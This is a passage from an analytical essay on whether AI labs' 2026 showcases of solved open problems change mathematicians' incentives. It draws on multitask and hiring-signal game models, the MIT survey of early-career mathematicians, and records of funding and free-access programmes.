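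These results depend on k being positive. With k = −0.5, raising w1 from 1 to 1.5 would increase explaining from 2 to 2.33, because solving would make explaining easier. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes a past like this second case, when solving problems also helped with goals such as training students and building theories. He expects that if mathematicians pursue one of these goals too hard, progress on it will stop helping with the others, and he thinks AI makes this more likely.

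Evidence from universities suggests that academic tasks can be substitutes. Using a natural experiment, De Philippis (2021, *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*) found that professors who faced stronger incentives to do research moved effort from teaching to research. But weaker researchers also left, and they tended to be weaker teachers, so the average effect on teaching was ambiguous. Explaining a theorem to colleagues is closer to research than undergraduate teaching is, so k could be smaller for a mathematician than this result suggests, or even negative.

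The model also shows why the effects of publicity are hard to separate from those of AI capability. Suppose AI makes solving easier, so that the first term of the cost falls from ½a1² to ⅜a1², while both rewards stay at 1 and k is again 0.5. Solving then rises from 0.67 to 1, and explaining falls from 0.67 to 0.5. In the model, explaining could therefore decline after a showcase even if nobody had changed their mind about what to reward.

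### Which way a showcase moves the reward

Some mathematicians expect showcases to raise the reward for solving problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that the use of AI, and the kinds of problems it can address, may become "incentivized for its own sake", which would disrupt hiring, funding and recognition. Tao similarly says that the AI industry's financial incentives reward "demonstrable, quotable, benchmarkable achievement" on the measures that mathematicians have long used as proxies for their wider goals.

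Others describe a fall in the reward a human solver can expect. In September 2026, current and former mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology published an *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, objecting to an event at which participants would prompt AI models to solve open problems. They wrote that announcements of AI results harm the careers of people who are proving the same results. In the illustration, if an announcement convinces the mathematician that a model has an even chance of solving her problem first, which would leave her with nothing, her expected reward falls from 1 to 0.5 and she would stop solving problems.

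Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also expect solving problems to count for less, but they see this as an opportunity. They predict a move from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records towards understanding, judgment and communication. Tao wants mathematicians to make that change deliberately, with less emphasis on proving results first and more on explaining, refereeing and absorbing them.

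These views can be compatible, because w1 can differ between researchers. A researcher who uses AI to settle a famous question may gain, while another who has spent three years on that question may lose. The sources offer warnings, forecasts and recommendations, but none measures w1 before and after a showcase.

Mathematics also has no single employer who sets the rewards. Ellison (2002), in *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, modelled how a profession can settle on them through its journals. Academics divide their time between improving q, the importance of a paper's main ideas, and r, its other qualities, such as generality, exposition and links to earlier work. A paper is publishable if αq + (1 − α)r reaches a threshold. The weight α is a shared convention, and many values are stable because academics work on whatever they expect referees to reward.

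In Ellison's model, referees learn the convention from editors' decisions and from the revisions that others demand of them. They also slightly overrate their own papers, so they hold other authors to a slightly too high standard. Standards therefore drift slowly towards r, and Ellison offered this as an explanation for the growing length of papers in many fields. In the *Annals of Mathematics*, for example, the average article grew from about 22 pages in 1975 to 35 in 1999.

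This model gives one account of the third link, since a profession could change what it rewards even if the value of the work stayed the same. But referees in the model learn slowly, from decisions about papers, so a showcase would have a quick effect only if it changed the judgment of many referees or hiring committees at about the same time.

### When papers stop revealing ability

The largest reward for an early-career mathematician is usually a job. Hiring committees can't observe understanding directly, so they rely partly on papers as evidence of it.

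Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model how improvements in AI affect an employer's ability to judge contestants by their output. Contestants choose between creative effort, which yields more for abler people, and routine effort, which AI makes more productive for everyone. While AI is weak, the quality of contestants' output reveals their ability. Once AI is strong enough, they all rely on AI-assisted routine work, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

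The model was tested by measuring effort in nearly 1,500 programs submitted to machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants put in roughly 50% more creative effort than weaker ones, but about the same amount of routine effort. These competitions took place before generative AI became widespread, so the data support the model's account of weak AI but don't test the predicted collapse. The model also assumes that creative work remains beyond AI, which is hard to maintain for mathematics after the proofs of autumn 2026.

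Qiu and colleagues recommend giving top performers a larger share of the rewards, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom often recommend weaker incentives. The advice differs because creative effort in Qiu and colleagues' model improves the performance that the employer measures, so a bigger prize encourages it. Explaining a proof, however, adds nothing to a count of solved problems, so a bigger prize for solving them would not directly encourage explanation.

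Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, examines a similar problem among research assistants applying for doctoral places. If AI makes all of them more productive, more applicants with strong applications compete for the same number of places, so a strong application improves an applicant's chances by less. Applicants can end up worse off despite producing more.

### Pal and Park's hiring game

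Pal and Park add a test of understanding, such as an interview, to this kind of problem. Their game has three types of applicant, with high, medium or low potential, and goes as follows:

1. High- and medium-potential applicants each choose between deep study and shallow study with AI. Deep study always gives them an understanding of the field. Shallow study never does.
2. High-potential applicants write many papers either way. Medium-potential applicants write many only if they use AI. Low-potential applicants make no choice, write few papers and lack understanding.
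3. The recruiter sees whether an applicant has many or few papers and whether they pass the test. Applicants who understand the field always pass. Those who don't understand it fail with probability τ, the accuracy of the test, and otherwise pass by luck.
4. The recruiter hires or rejects the applicant.

A job is worth W to the applicant. Deep study reduces a high-potential applicant's utility by δH and a medium-potential applicant's by δM, where δH < δM < W. Shallow study does not reduce utility. For the recruiter, a hire with many papers is worth A, a hire who understands the field is worth B, a hire with both is worth A + B, and rejecting an applicant is worth r.

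Pal and Park look for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing alone. In each equilibrium, recruiters' beliefs about applicants also have to match what applicants actually do. In the basic game they find five equilibria in which nobody chooses at random:

| Equilibrium | Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Nobody | Nobody | Whenever A < r |
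| E2 | High-potential applicants | Applicants with many papers who pass | A < r, B ≥ (r − A)/μ1 and τW ≥ δH |
| E3 | High- and medium-potential applicants | Everyone who passes | A < r, B ≥ r/μ0 and τW ≥ δM |
| E4 | Medium-potential applicants | Applicants with few papers who pass | A < r and B ≥ r/μ0 |
| E5 | Nobody | Everyone with many papers | Whenever A ≥ r |

The population shares of applicants with high, medium and low potential are πH, πM and πL. If only those with high potential study deeply, the share of applicants with many papers and a pass who understand the field is μ1 = πH / (πH + (1 − τ)πM). If those with medium potential study deeply, the corresponding share for applicants with few papers and a pass is μ0 = πM / (πM + (1 − τ)πL).

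In E1, nobody studies deeply, so everyone who passes the test has been lucky, and recruiters rationally ignore a pass. An applicant who did study deeply would look just like the lucky ones, so the effort would not improve their chances of being hired. E1 can therefore persist even if recruiters value understanding very highly. When papers alone justify hiring someone, E5 is the only equilibrium, and the test has no effect however accurate it is.

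In E4, the strangest result, recruiters assume that all applicants with many papers are shallow AI users and reject them. High-potential applicants would write many papers even if they studied deeply, so they would be rejected either way and have no reason to study deeply. Medium-potential applicants can prove themselves by writing few papers and passing the test.

### What a better test changes

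Suppose 20 of 100 applicants have high potential, 40 medium and 40 low, and that A = 0.4 and r = 1. If only the high-potential applicants study deeply, all 20 pass with many papers. The 40 medium-potential applicants use AI and also have many papers.

With a test accuracy of 0.5, 20 of those 40 AI users pass by luck. The recruiter then sees 40 applicants who have many papers and passed the test, and half of them understand the field. Hiring one of them is worthwhile if 0.4 + 0.5·B is at least 1, so B must be at least 1.2. With an accuracy of 0.9, only four AI users pass, so 20 of the 24 applicants (83%) understand the field, and B must be at least 0.6/0.833 = 0.72.

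A more accurate test therefore makes E2 possible even when recruiters value understanding less. If B is 1, E1 is the only equilibrium with the less accurate test, but both E1 and E2 are possible with the more accurate one. With the same applicants, recruiters and test, it can then happen either that the most promising people study deeply or that nobody does, depending on what applicants and recruiters expect of each other.

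The more accurate test also lowers the value of B needed for E3 and E4, from 1.5 to 1.1. E3 would give the best hires in this example, because 94% of the people hired would understand the field. Pal and Park show that whether E2 or E3 gives better hires depends only on the mix of applicants. E2 does better when low-potential applicants are common enough, since it excludes all of them.

### What applicants and recruiters learn to do

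To see which equilibria people might reach, Pal and Park simulated separate populations of high-potential applicants, medium-potential applicants and recruiters, with 30 members each. Members compare payoffs with another member of their population and tend to copy that member's strategy if it is doing better. If the other member's payoff is 0.2 higher, for example, the chance of copying is 73%. Very rarely, a member tries a new strategy at random. Pal and Park set W and r at 1, the costs of deep study at 0.2 and 0.4, and the shares of high, medium and low potential at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

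When A was at least r, everyone learned to study shallowly and recruiters learned to hire based on papers alone. When A was below r, deep study spread only if recruiters valued understanding enough and the test was accurate. When the test's accuracy was 0.5, high-potential applicants rarely studied deeply, even where E2 existed. When the test was more accurate and B was high, reverse sorting (as in E4) was common at low A, and high-potential applicants studied deeply more often as A approached r.

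The formulas explain this pattern. At E1, with A = 0.4 and a test accuracy of 0.9, a single high-potential applicant who studies deeply loses 0.2 and gains nothing, so deep study has practically no chance of spreading. A recruiter who starts hiring applicants who have few papers but passed the test loses only 0.02 on average, because some low-potential applicants pass by luck. This hiring rule has about a 0.55% chance of spreading to all recruiters. Once it does, medium-potential applicants gain by studying deeply, and the market reaches E4.

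The rule that leads to E2 is to hire applicants who have many papers and pass the test. It initially gives recruiters a lower payoff, and its chance of taking over is only about 0.02%. As A approaches r, this disadvantage almost disappears and E2 becomes easier to reach. When test accuracy is 0.5, even the route to E4 with the smaller payoff loss has only about a one-in-five-million chance.

In an extended version, high-potential applicants who use AI can write more papers than anyone else. Recruiters can tell from the long list of papers that these applicants studied shallowly, but hire them anyway if A is at least half of r. Deep study among high-potential applicants therefore disappears at a lower value of A than before. Even below that level, it can disappear by chance. When nobody submits such a list, recruiters lose nothing by becoming willing to accept one, and once enough of them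 are willing, high-potential applicants switch to AI. When Pal and Park barred recruiters from accepting these lists, deep study became more common than in the basic game. They suggest that departments commit to such a rule before any applicant submits such a list.

The models also predict that no department can change the market alone. The first department to reward a pass would hire AI users who got lucky, and applicants would change their behavior only once enough other departments did the same. By contrast, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, argues in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that committees should state what they value and reward it in the current hiring round, without waiting for others.

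The disagreement depends on whether mathematics is already in the trap. Most people finishing doctorates in 2026 began before AI could do research, so many will have studied deeply. A department that acts now could identify them with a good interview, which is impossible in E1. Harlev's advice is sound for now, while Pal and Park's warning would apply to a later generation that trained with AI from the start.

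### Where a showcase could enter the game

The outcome of this game depends on cheap access to AI. Publicity has no role of its own, and Pal and Park cite announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of what models can do. On the wider dispute, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly argues that aiming AI at famous problems is not itself the harm, since anyone with access to the models can do it. If that is right, applicants would face much the same choice between deep and shallow study even if the labs had never publicised a proof.

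A showcase could still affect the game by changing A, the value that recruiters place on papers. If publicity about solved problems raised A to the level of r, only E5 would remain and deep study would disappear. Below that level, raising A makes E2 easier to sustain, because papers contribute more to the value of each hire. In the worked example with the more accurate test, raising A from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the required B from 0.72 to 0.48, while lowering A to 0.2 raises it to 0.96.

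This complicates the multitask model's lesson that a lower reward for solving encourages explaining. Pal and Park favour limits on publication counts because these reduce A and make E5 less likely. Their formula supports such limits where papers alone can get someone a job. But where committees already demand evidence of understanding, reducing A further could make them less willing to hire high-potential applicants who have both papers and that evidence.

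Publicity could also change W. A student who concludes from a famous AI proof that mathematicians will lose standing may value an academic job less. Deep study is worthwhile in E2 only if τW is at least δH. With δH = 0.2, W must be at least 0.4 if the test accuracy is 0.5, but only about 0.22 if it is 0.9. A more accurate test would therefore keep deep study worthwhile after a larger fall in W.

A lab's demonstration would most plausibly affect a field's incentives by changing expectations. Several equilibria can exist with the same payoffs and the same test, so an event that everyone sees could move a market from E2 to E1 by changing only what people expect. Suppose a lab announces a proof, and students conclude that committees will no longer trust anyone's papers. If the students then stop studying deeply, committees that see this will be right to distrust the papers. An improvement in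 AI that got little publicity might not have this effect, because each student would be less sure that others had noticed it.

If applicants changed how they study after a lab announced an internal model but before the lab released it, access to the model again could not be the direct cause. But they may be preparing for a release they expect soon, in which case they would have done the same after reading about the model in a technical journal.

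Pal and Park acknowledge several limits. Understanding in their game is all or nothing, and an applicant's potential and method of study completely determine how many papers they write. The costs of study, the mix of applicants and the accuracy of the test stay fixed, even if behaviour changes. Most importantly, the game assumes that nobody can gain understanding while using AI for research. If students can learn this way, the choice between papers and understanding is less stark than in the game, and cheap AI could make deep study easier.

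The game also leaves out decisions that influence the effect of showcases. Applicants can't choose a different problem, move to another branch of mathematics or leave for industry, and they get no payoff for explaining results to others. Everyone who understands the field passes the interview, so a stricter test never excludes good candidates who perform badly under pressure. Neither model includes the choice to avoid graph theory after an AI proof, as Clara did in the earlier example.

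## What early-career mathematicians report

The formal models leave out the decision to quit mathematics. Three doctoral students at MIT surveyed early-career mathematicians about this decision and posted the results on 29 October 2026. About 70% of respondents said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July. The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians have become more pessimistic, but weak evidence that the labs' choice of demonstration tasks is the reason.

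### The MIT survey

The students had planned a small questionnaire to gather opinions for a letter to their department about the difficulties AI was causing, according to DeepTech's Chinese-language account, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, mainly in the United States, and 268 people answered it anonymously. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, describes the respondents as mostly graduate students, with some postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate).

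The most widely quoted question was whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had risen or fallen over the last couple of months. The table combines Romero's figures with the more precise ones in Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*.

| Subject of the question | Pessimistic answer | Optimistic answer | Link in the causal chain |
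|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher | Behaviour, but only as people expect it |
| Path to a permanent post | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | Expected rewards |
| Motivation for research | 77% less | 10% more | Behaviour, if motivation affects effort |

On all three questions, pessimists outnumber optimists by more than seven to one. Radar Digital also reports that 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so and 56% were undecided. The 8% is only about 21 people even if it refers to all 268 respondents.

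### How many might leave

Most people with doctorates leave academia. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that in science and engineering in general, 53% leave at the end of the doctorate and only 30% eventually get a permanent academic post. Some of the 21 would therefore have left without AI. Finding out how many of the undecided leave will require asking them again in a year or two.

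The 70% figure also gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it is consistent with both a small and a large drop in the number who continue. Suppose 100 doctoral students each start with a 47% chance of continuing, the share left after 53% leave. If 70 of them become 10 percentage points less likely to continue and nine become 10 points more likely, the expected number who continue falls from 47 to about 41. If the 70 become 40 points less likely instead, it falls to about 20.

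The respondents were volunteers, and the students who ran the survey warn that the sample is not representative. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. If people whose chances had fallen were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 54% of those who saw the questionnaire. If they were four times as likely, they would make up 37%. The direction of the result is much more certain than the exact percentage, because falls and rises would be equally common only if people whose chances had fallen were nearly eight times as likely to respond as people whose chances had risen.

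### What could have changed their minds

Capability, publicity and public access all increased between mid-July and the end of October. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. OpenAI followed with its ten results in August, Navier–Stokes in September and 372 problems in October, and by September it was also selling GPT-6 Astra. Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, estimates that a few months earlier, any one of July's big results would have earned a young mathematician a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post. If he is right, the reward for solving such a problem fell very quickly, but his estimate doesn't separate the effects of capability, publicity and access.

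None of the survey questions that Romero, DeepTech and Radar Digital describe separates reactions to the labs' conduct from reactions to the existence of capable models. One asked how respondents would feel if an AI solved a problem they were working on. Of those who answered, 76.5% would be unhappy, with 86 people choosing "very unhappy" and six choosing "very happy". But the question applies to any AI, whoever runs it and whether or not anyone publicises the result. There is also no matching figure for losing a problem to a human rival, which mathematicians have always disliked too. Nearly 70% of respondents worried that research money was moving to private AI labs, but that concerns the labs' share of funding, not how they choose their tasks.

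A later survey could separate the effect of publicity from that of the AI proof itself by randomly giving each half of its sample a different story. In the first, a lab announces that its model has solved a famous problem in the respondent's subject. In the second, the same AI proof appears in a journal without publicity. If the first story lowered expectations more than the second, publicity would be part of the cause.

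Some written answers describe the mechanism in more detail. One respondent explained the poor job prospects by comparing the $40,000 a year that a university pays a postdoc with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. This argument concerns employers' choices, the third link in the chain, and depends on what the models can do and how much they cost. Another respondent, who works in pure mathematics, said that after several major AI announcements this year, papers their collaborators were writing were no longer worth publishing. This account connects the labs' results directly to the reward for human work. However, a proof can make a weaker result unpublishable as soon as it is available, even if nobody promotes it.

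Some people were already worried before July. In February, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, answered a letter asking whether science would still be an interesting subject to pursue. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who apparently received the same letter, thought mathematics was fairly safe because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. A month later, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* noted that no AI had yet solved a major open problem that most mathematicians had heard of and many had tried. Both reassurances depended on what models couldn't do, so better models would have undermined them even without a publicity campaign, though most mathematicians learned about those models from the labs' announcements.

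### Comparisons with other fields

Cuts to research funding could also explain pessimism among young researchers in the United States. The Association of American Universities describes a survey of research trainees taken after the federal government disrupted science funding in early 2025. In that survey, 76% were satisfied or neutral about having pursued a doctorate, down from 92% six months earlier. The MIT students asked respondents about changes since mid-July 2026, and respondents should already have taken the 2025 cuts into account by then. But they may not have kept strictly to that period in their answers, especially if they had been anxious for longer.

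*Existential dread* (2026) covers physicists' reactions to the same kind of funding changes. Its respondents included 101 graduate students and postdocs at a September 2025 conference for women and gender minorities in physics. Their dread is about federal money, so similar language from young mathematicians isn't by itself a sign that AI is responsible. Neither survey can serve as a control for the MIT one, because the questions and dates differ. A control would require asking young physicists how their own chances had changed since July 2026.

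Public policy researchers seem more comfortable with AI. PolicyViz (2026) summarises a survey, conducted in April and May 2026, of 322 members of a professional association, and calls the results a general embrace of AI tools. In the previous year, 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis, and nearly two-thirds used one at least weekly.

As in the other survey, the young mathematicians use AI heavily, but their answers show that heavy use is a poor measure of approval. Among those who told the MIT students how they use it, 85% search the literature with it, 68% look for errors, 54% prove specific results and 13% have generated complete proofs. Yet 54.8% of those who rated the experience dislike using AI in their research, and 31% like it. More than 60% of the users pay for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200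 a month on ChatGPT Pro. DeepTech attributes the spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

In another questionnaire, *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) asks mathematicians to answer in their own words, so it produces no percentages. Hagen, who works at the University of Bristol, checks that contributors are involved in mathematical research and publishes their answers. He does not present the questionnaire as a rigorous survey. Some questions are about contributors' place in the profession and the economy, which could help to show whether people in insecure jobs react differently. One reader asked for an anonymous multiple-choice survey instead, to learn what people other than the vocal few think. The MIT results came out five days later. The Advisory Group has consulted more people, over 600 mathematicians, but it did so to advise on how labs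 release results.

### Leaving for reasons other than job security

An anonymous doctoral student who had intended to pursue an academic career now plans to leave academia after finishing the doctorate. The student explains why in *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog run by mathematicians. The student enjoys spending weeks failing to prove a lemma, an intermediate step in a larger proof, and believes the profession is moving away from this work. The decision is not about job security or AI's superior ability.

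The student writes that OpenAI's release of 6 October "only reinforces my conviction", so it was not the original cause. The student was more troubled that established mathematicians greeted the release with excitement and looked forward to handing technical work to AI. This is unusually direct testimony about the third and fourth links, in which senior people reveal that they value a kind of work less and a junior person decides to leave. But the senior mathematicians were celebrating what the model could do, and they might have felt the same about an equally capable model that arrived without a mass release.

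The student also rejects the alternative that Tao and others propose, which is to put more emphasis on explaining and organising results. "There is a clear distinction between understanding an argument and discovering one yourself," the student writes. The student's practical objection is that established researchers developed their judgment through years of work on hard problems and have not said how their students would acquire it without that work.

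Many respondents to the MIT survey share the first objection. More than half said they would rather leave if research became only "proof digestion", meaning explaining and organising proofs that AI has produced. Asked why they chose mathematics, they mentioned problem-solving third most often, after understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks. You can inspect every plank and cross safely, but if you have never climbed through the valley you won't understand why the bridge has to be there. Others doubted that any funder would pay large numbers of young people to digest proofs, or expected AI to take over that work as well.

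In the multitask model, a lower reward for solving problems can lead mathematicians to explain more, but the model assumes that they stay in the field. If many leave, there may be less explanation as well as fewer human proofs.

In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu wrote, "This ruined my morning," and added that top mathematicians were also "crashing out". Coda Story identifies the writer as Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, and dates the essay to 2 August, the day after OpenAI released its ten results. The model was still internal, so the essay is good evidence that an announcement can change a young mathematician's outlook before the model is released. Chu doesn't describe changing career plans.

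Forecasts may discourage people too. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he told them they might be "graduating into a profession that might not even exist". The audience responded angrily and interrupted every slide with questions.

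Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, puts much of the blame for low morale on forecasts such as Jacob Tsimerman's. Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, predicted at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, particularly because it demoralises the young, and argues that the AI proofs don't justify it even where they are correct. He is one of the few writers to separate what people say about AI from what it can do, but he offers no evidence that students who heard the forecast became more discouraged than those who only knew about the proofs. Tsimerman might still have made the forecast if the labs had chosen different showcases.

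In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, Tim Santens writes that much could be said about the labs' behaviour, but that the existence of the models is enough to force "a massive transformation" of mathematical research. In his view, better conduct by the labs would affect how the transition feels more than how it turns out.

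### Why people share less

Some respondents to the MIT survey have already become more secretive. DeepTech reports that they hesitate to discuss current projects on social media or at conferences, leave suggestions for future research out of their papers and are careful even in casual conversation. One research group welcomed a visitor and described a problem it had been struggling with for months. Everyone agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof.

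A colleague broke the agreement, and no lab had chosen the problem. Radar Digital likewise reports that respondents fear colleagues will use AI to solve their problems first. Both suggest that the secrecy comes more from wide access to AI than from showcases. The Navier–Stokes affair, in which OpenAI acted on a rumour, gives mathematicians a separate reason to fear the labs. Researchers could distinguish the two fears in a survey by asking mathematicians whom they are hiding their ideas from.

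Klainerman proposes an academic AI consortium with enforceable guarantees for unpublished ideas. That could reassure people who worry about typing their ideas into a company's product, but it would not have stopped the visitor.

AI can lead to collaboration as well as races. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a discovery by Aluna that overlapped with work mathematicians were already doing. Aluna invited them to write a joint paper instead of publishing first. Nobody has counted how often each outcome occurs, and people who had a problem solved by someone else first have more reason to describe it in a survey about AI.

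Access to the tools has also changed how some students learn. Some respondents said that when they took a question to an adviser, the adviser told them to ask an AI. Others said that professors had repeatedly sent them AI-generated proofs to check. More than half of respondents rated their department's response to AI as poor. Departments could change this behaviour whatever the labs decide to demonstrate.

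### People who welcome the change

At the July congress in Philadelphia, the reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, from leading professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised that many were optimistic. The interviews came before the releases of August, September and October, so the contrast with the less cheerful MIT survey may reflect the dates as well as the people involved.

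Career stage probably matters too. Baker (2026), an established mathematician, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. He has used it to prove and formalize new theorems and to write software. He also wants mathematicians to protect what matters in their profession before AI destroys it. Someone with a secure post can enjoy faster results without needing the next theorem to get a job. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect graduate students to feel the upheaval most.

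A showcase can raise the standing of human work. Roman Sauer wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that a favourite technique of his, and two papers based on it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Steven Miller had the opposite experience and accused OpenAI of plagiarism in August.

The collection doesn't give its contributors' career stages, so it can't show whether senior people are generally happier about AI. The MIT students surveyed only people who did not yet have a permanent post. Asking tenured mathematicians the same questions would show how much of the pessimism comes from being early in a career.

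## Funding, posts and rules: the record in mathematics

Unlike surveys of what young mathematicians expect, budgets, job adverts and written rules show what institutions have already done. The clearest change since the showcases came in October 2026, when the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians check and understand AI results. Several other programmes for AI in mathematics were running before that summer's results. The people who changed publishing rules or proposed new hiring criteria mainly blame AI tools that anyone can use.

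The order of events rules out some explanations, since a showcase cannot have caused a decision that came before it.

| Date | Demonstration | Change in money or rules |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad scores | |
| September 2025 | | AI for Math Fund's first 29 projects; new federally funded institute for computer-aided reasoning |
| 20 May 2026 | Unit distance result | |
| 29 July 2026 | | OpenAI offers free access to 100,000 researchers |
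| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI's ten results | |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | |
| 1 October 2026 | | arXiv limits submissions to two a month |
| 5 October 2026 | | Etingof and Gerovitch propose new hiring criteria |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's 372 results | |
| 15 October 2026 | | The $15 million programme |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI widens free access; $70 million for research posts in New York |

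### Money that came before the open problems

Funders began paying for AI in mathematics before it had produced a famous proof. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit organisation, and XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched the AI for Math Fund, promising $9.2 million for new tools. They cited the growing number of researchers, including some leading mathematicians, who were already adopting AI. In September 2025, MIT News reported on the first 29 winning projects, one of which is meant to connect a large database of number theory to Lean's library of formalized mathematics. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) puts the first grants at $18 million, nearly twice the launch figure and about $620,000 per team.

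The winners were announced two months after the Olympiad results and eight months before the unit distance announcement. The fund had to invite and judge proposals first, so the Olympiad can hardly have prompted the programme, though it may have encouraged the larger total. The grants can still affect what people work on. Leykin, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, called his grant "a foothold in a new world" and an opportunity to get past the hype. It pays him to build tools, which the two-task model of solving and explaining leaves out.

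Public funding was shifting in the same direction. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports a group of mathematics institutes, including the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2025. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes a workshop that the new institute held the next month with an older one in Berkeley. At the workshop, mathematicians spent a week translating the theory of partial differential equations into Lean. That theory includes the Navier–Stokes equations, but the workshop took place 11 months before OpenAI's proof.

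DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called expMath that explicitly aims to speed up progress in pure mathematics. Collas (2026) writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the programme's projects connect AI with subjects from number theory to homotopy theory, the study of shapes that can be continuously deformed into one another. Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, wrote most of the essay in the last week of July 2026, so expMath also predates the August release.

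Collas thinks governments were funding mathematics the wrong way long before AI. "We are funded as if theorems were the product," he writes, with teaching as the official justification. In his view, the real product is human understanding. Grants and publication counts reward theorems, and nothing directly rewards understanding. He argues that AI has exposed this mistake by making theorems easy to produce. OpenAI announced its ten results as he was finishing the essay, and he says they fitted his argument without changing it. He is one writer judging his own consistency, but his essay is evidence against the idea that the showcases created the worry about what mathematics rewards.

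Changes in the NSF's mathematics budget are, for now, a poor test of whether AI labs' showcases affect funding. The 2026 federal budget year ran from October 2025 to September 2026, and agencies draft their requests many months in advance. A cut that year would more likely reflect the pressure on federal science that began in early 2025, well before any model solved a well-known open problem.

### Free access for researchers

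On 29 July 2026, between two of its showcases, OpenAI made its largest offer to academics. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised free use of the company's best public models to 10,000 researchers that summer and to 100,000 through 2027. The offer covered science and engineering as well as mathematics. Successful applicants could each invite up to four collaborators from their own institution, which had to be a degree-granting university or college with a high level of research activity.

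The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to outside scientific research. That total also includes $50 million for research institutions and work with the US Department of Energy. OpenAI gives no separate figure for mathematics. A dollar of this commitment isn't equivalent to a dollar of grant money, because much of what researchers receive is use of the company's own product, which costs OpenAI less than a customer would pay and which a department can't use to fund a postdoc's salary.

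OpenAI gave two main reasons. It did not want the benefits of advanced AI to stay with a few companies and rich laboratories, and it wanted researchers' feedback on where its models were useful and where they fell short. It also cited demand, saying about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. The company said its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention" and to let researchers pursue the questions they knew best. Three days later, it announced its own solutions to ten long-standing problems.

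More than 13,000 people applied in the first round, requesting up to 65,000 places for themselves and their collaborators. OpenAI decided to fill the 10,000 available places by a lottery among eligible applicants. The choice of recipients is therefore unlikely to steer researchers towards particular subjects, although the programme may well steer them towards using AI.

The lottery is also an unusually good way to separate the effects of access and publicity. Winners and losers all wanted the tools and saw the same announcements that summer. If winners later changed their research topics more than losers did, access would be the likely cause. If both groups changed equally, publicity or general progress in AI would be a better explanation. The comparison would understate the effect of access, because losers could buy subscriptions, as most AI users in the MIT survey already had.

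In November, OpenAI raised its target to 200,000 researchers. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators. They provide ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than the Pro service that many of the surveyed mathematicians pay for. OpenAI also replaced the lottery with first come, first served, which favours people who were already following its announcements and makes the second round much less useful for research.

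OpenAI withdrew from the Mathathon, one of its plans for mathematics, after an open letter against the event. The withdrawal is good evidence that a lab will give up a showcase under pressure, but it gives no reason to think the event would have changed anyone's funding.

### The $15 million programme

The Simons Foundation (2026) announced its programme with OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October, saying it would help mathematicians navigate the rapid rise of AI in their field. The foundation was already a major supporter of mathematics and had helped fund the development of Lean.

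EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the $15 million as a mixture of money and resources. The foundation will award it based on proposals, so neither company runs the selection. The awards will support workshops, conferences and other activities where researchers assess AI-assisted results, compare views on using them and develop standards for reviewing them. Recipients will also get AI tools and computing from both companies.

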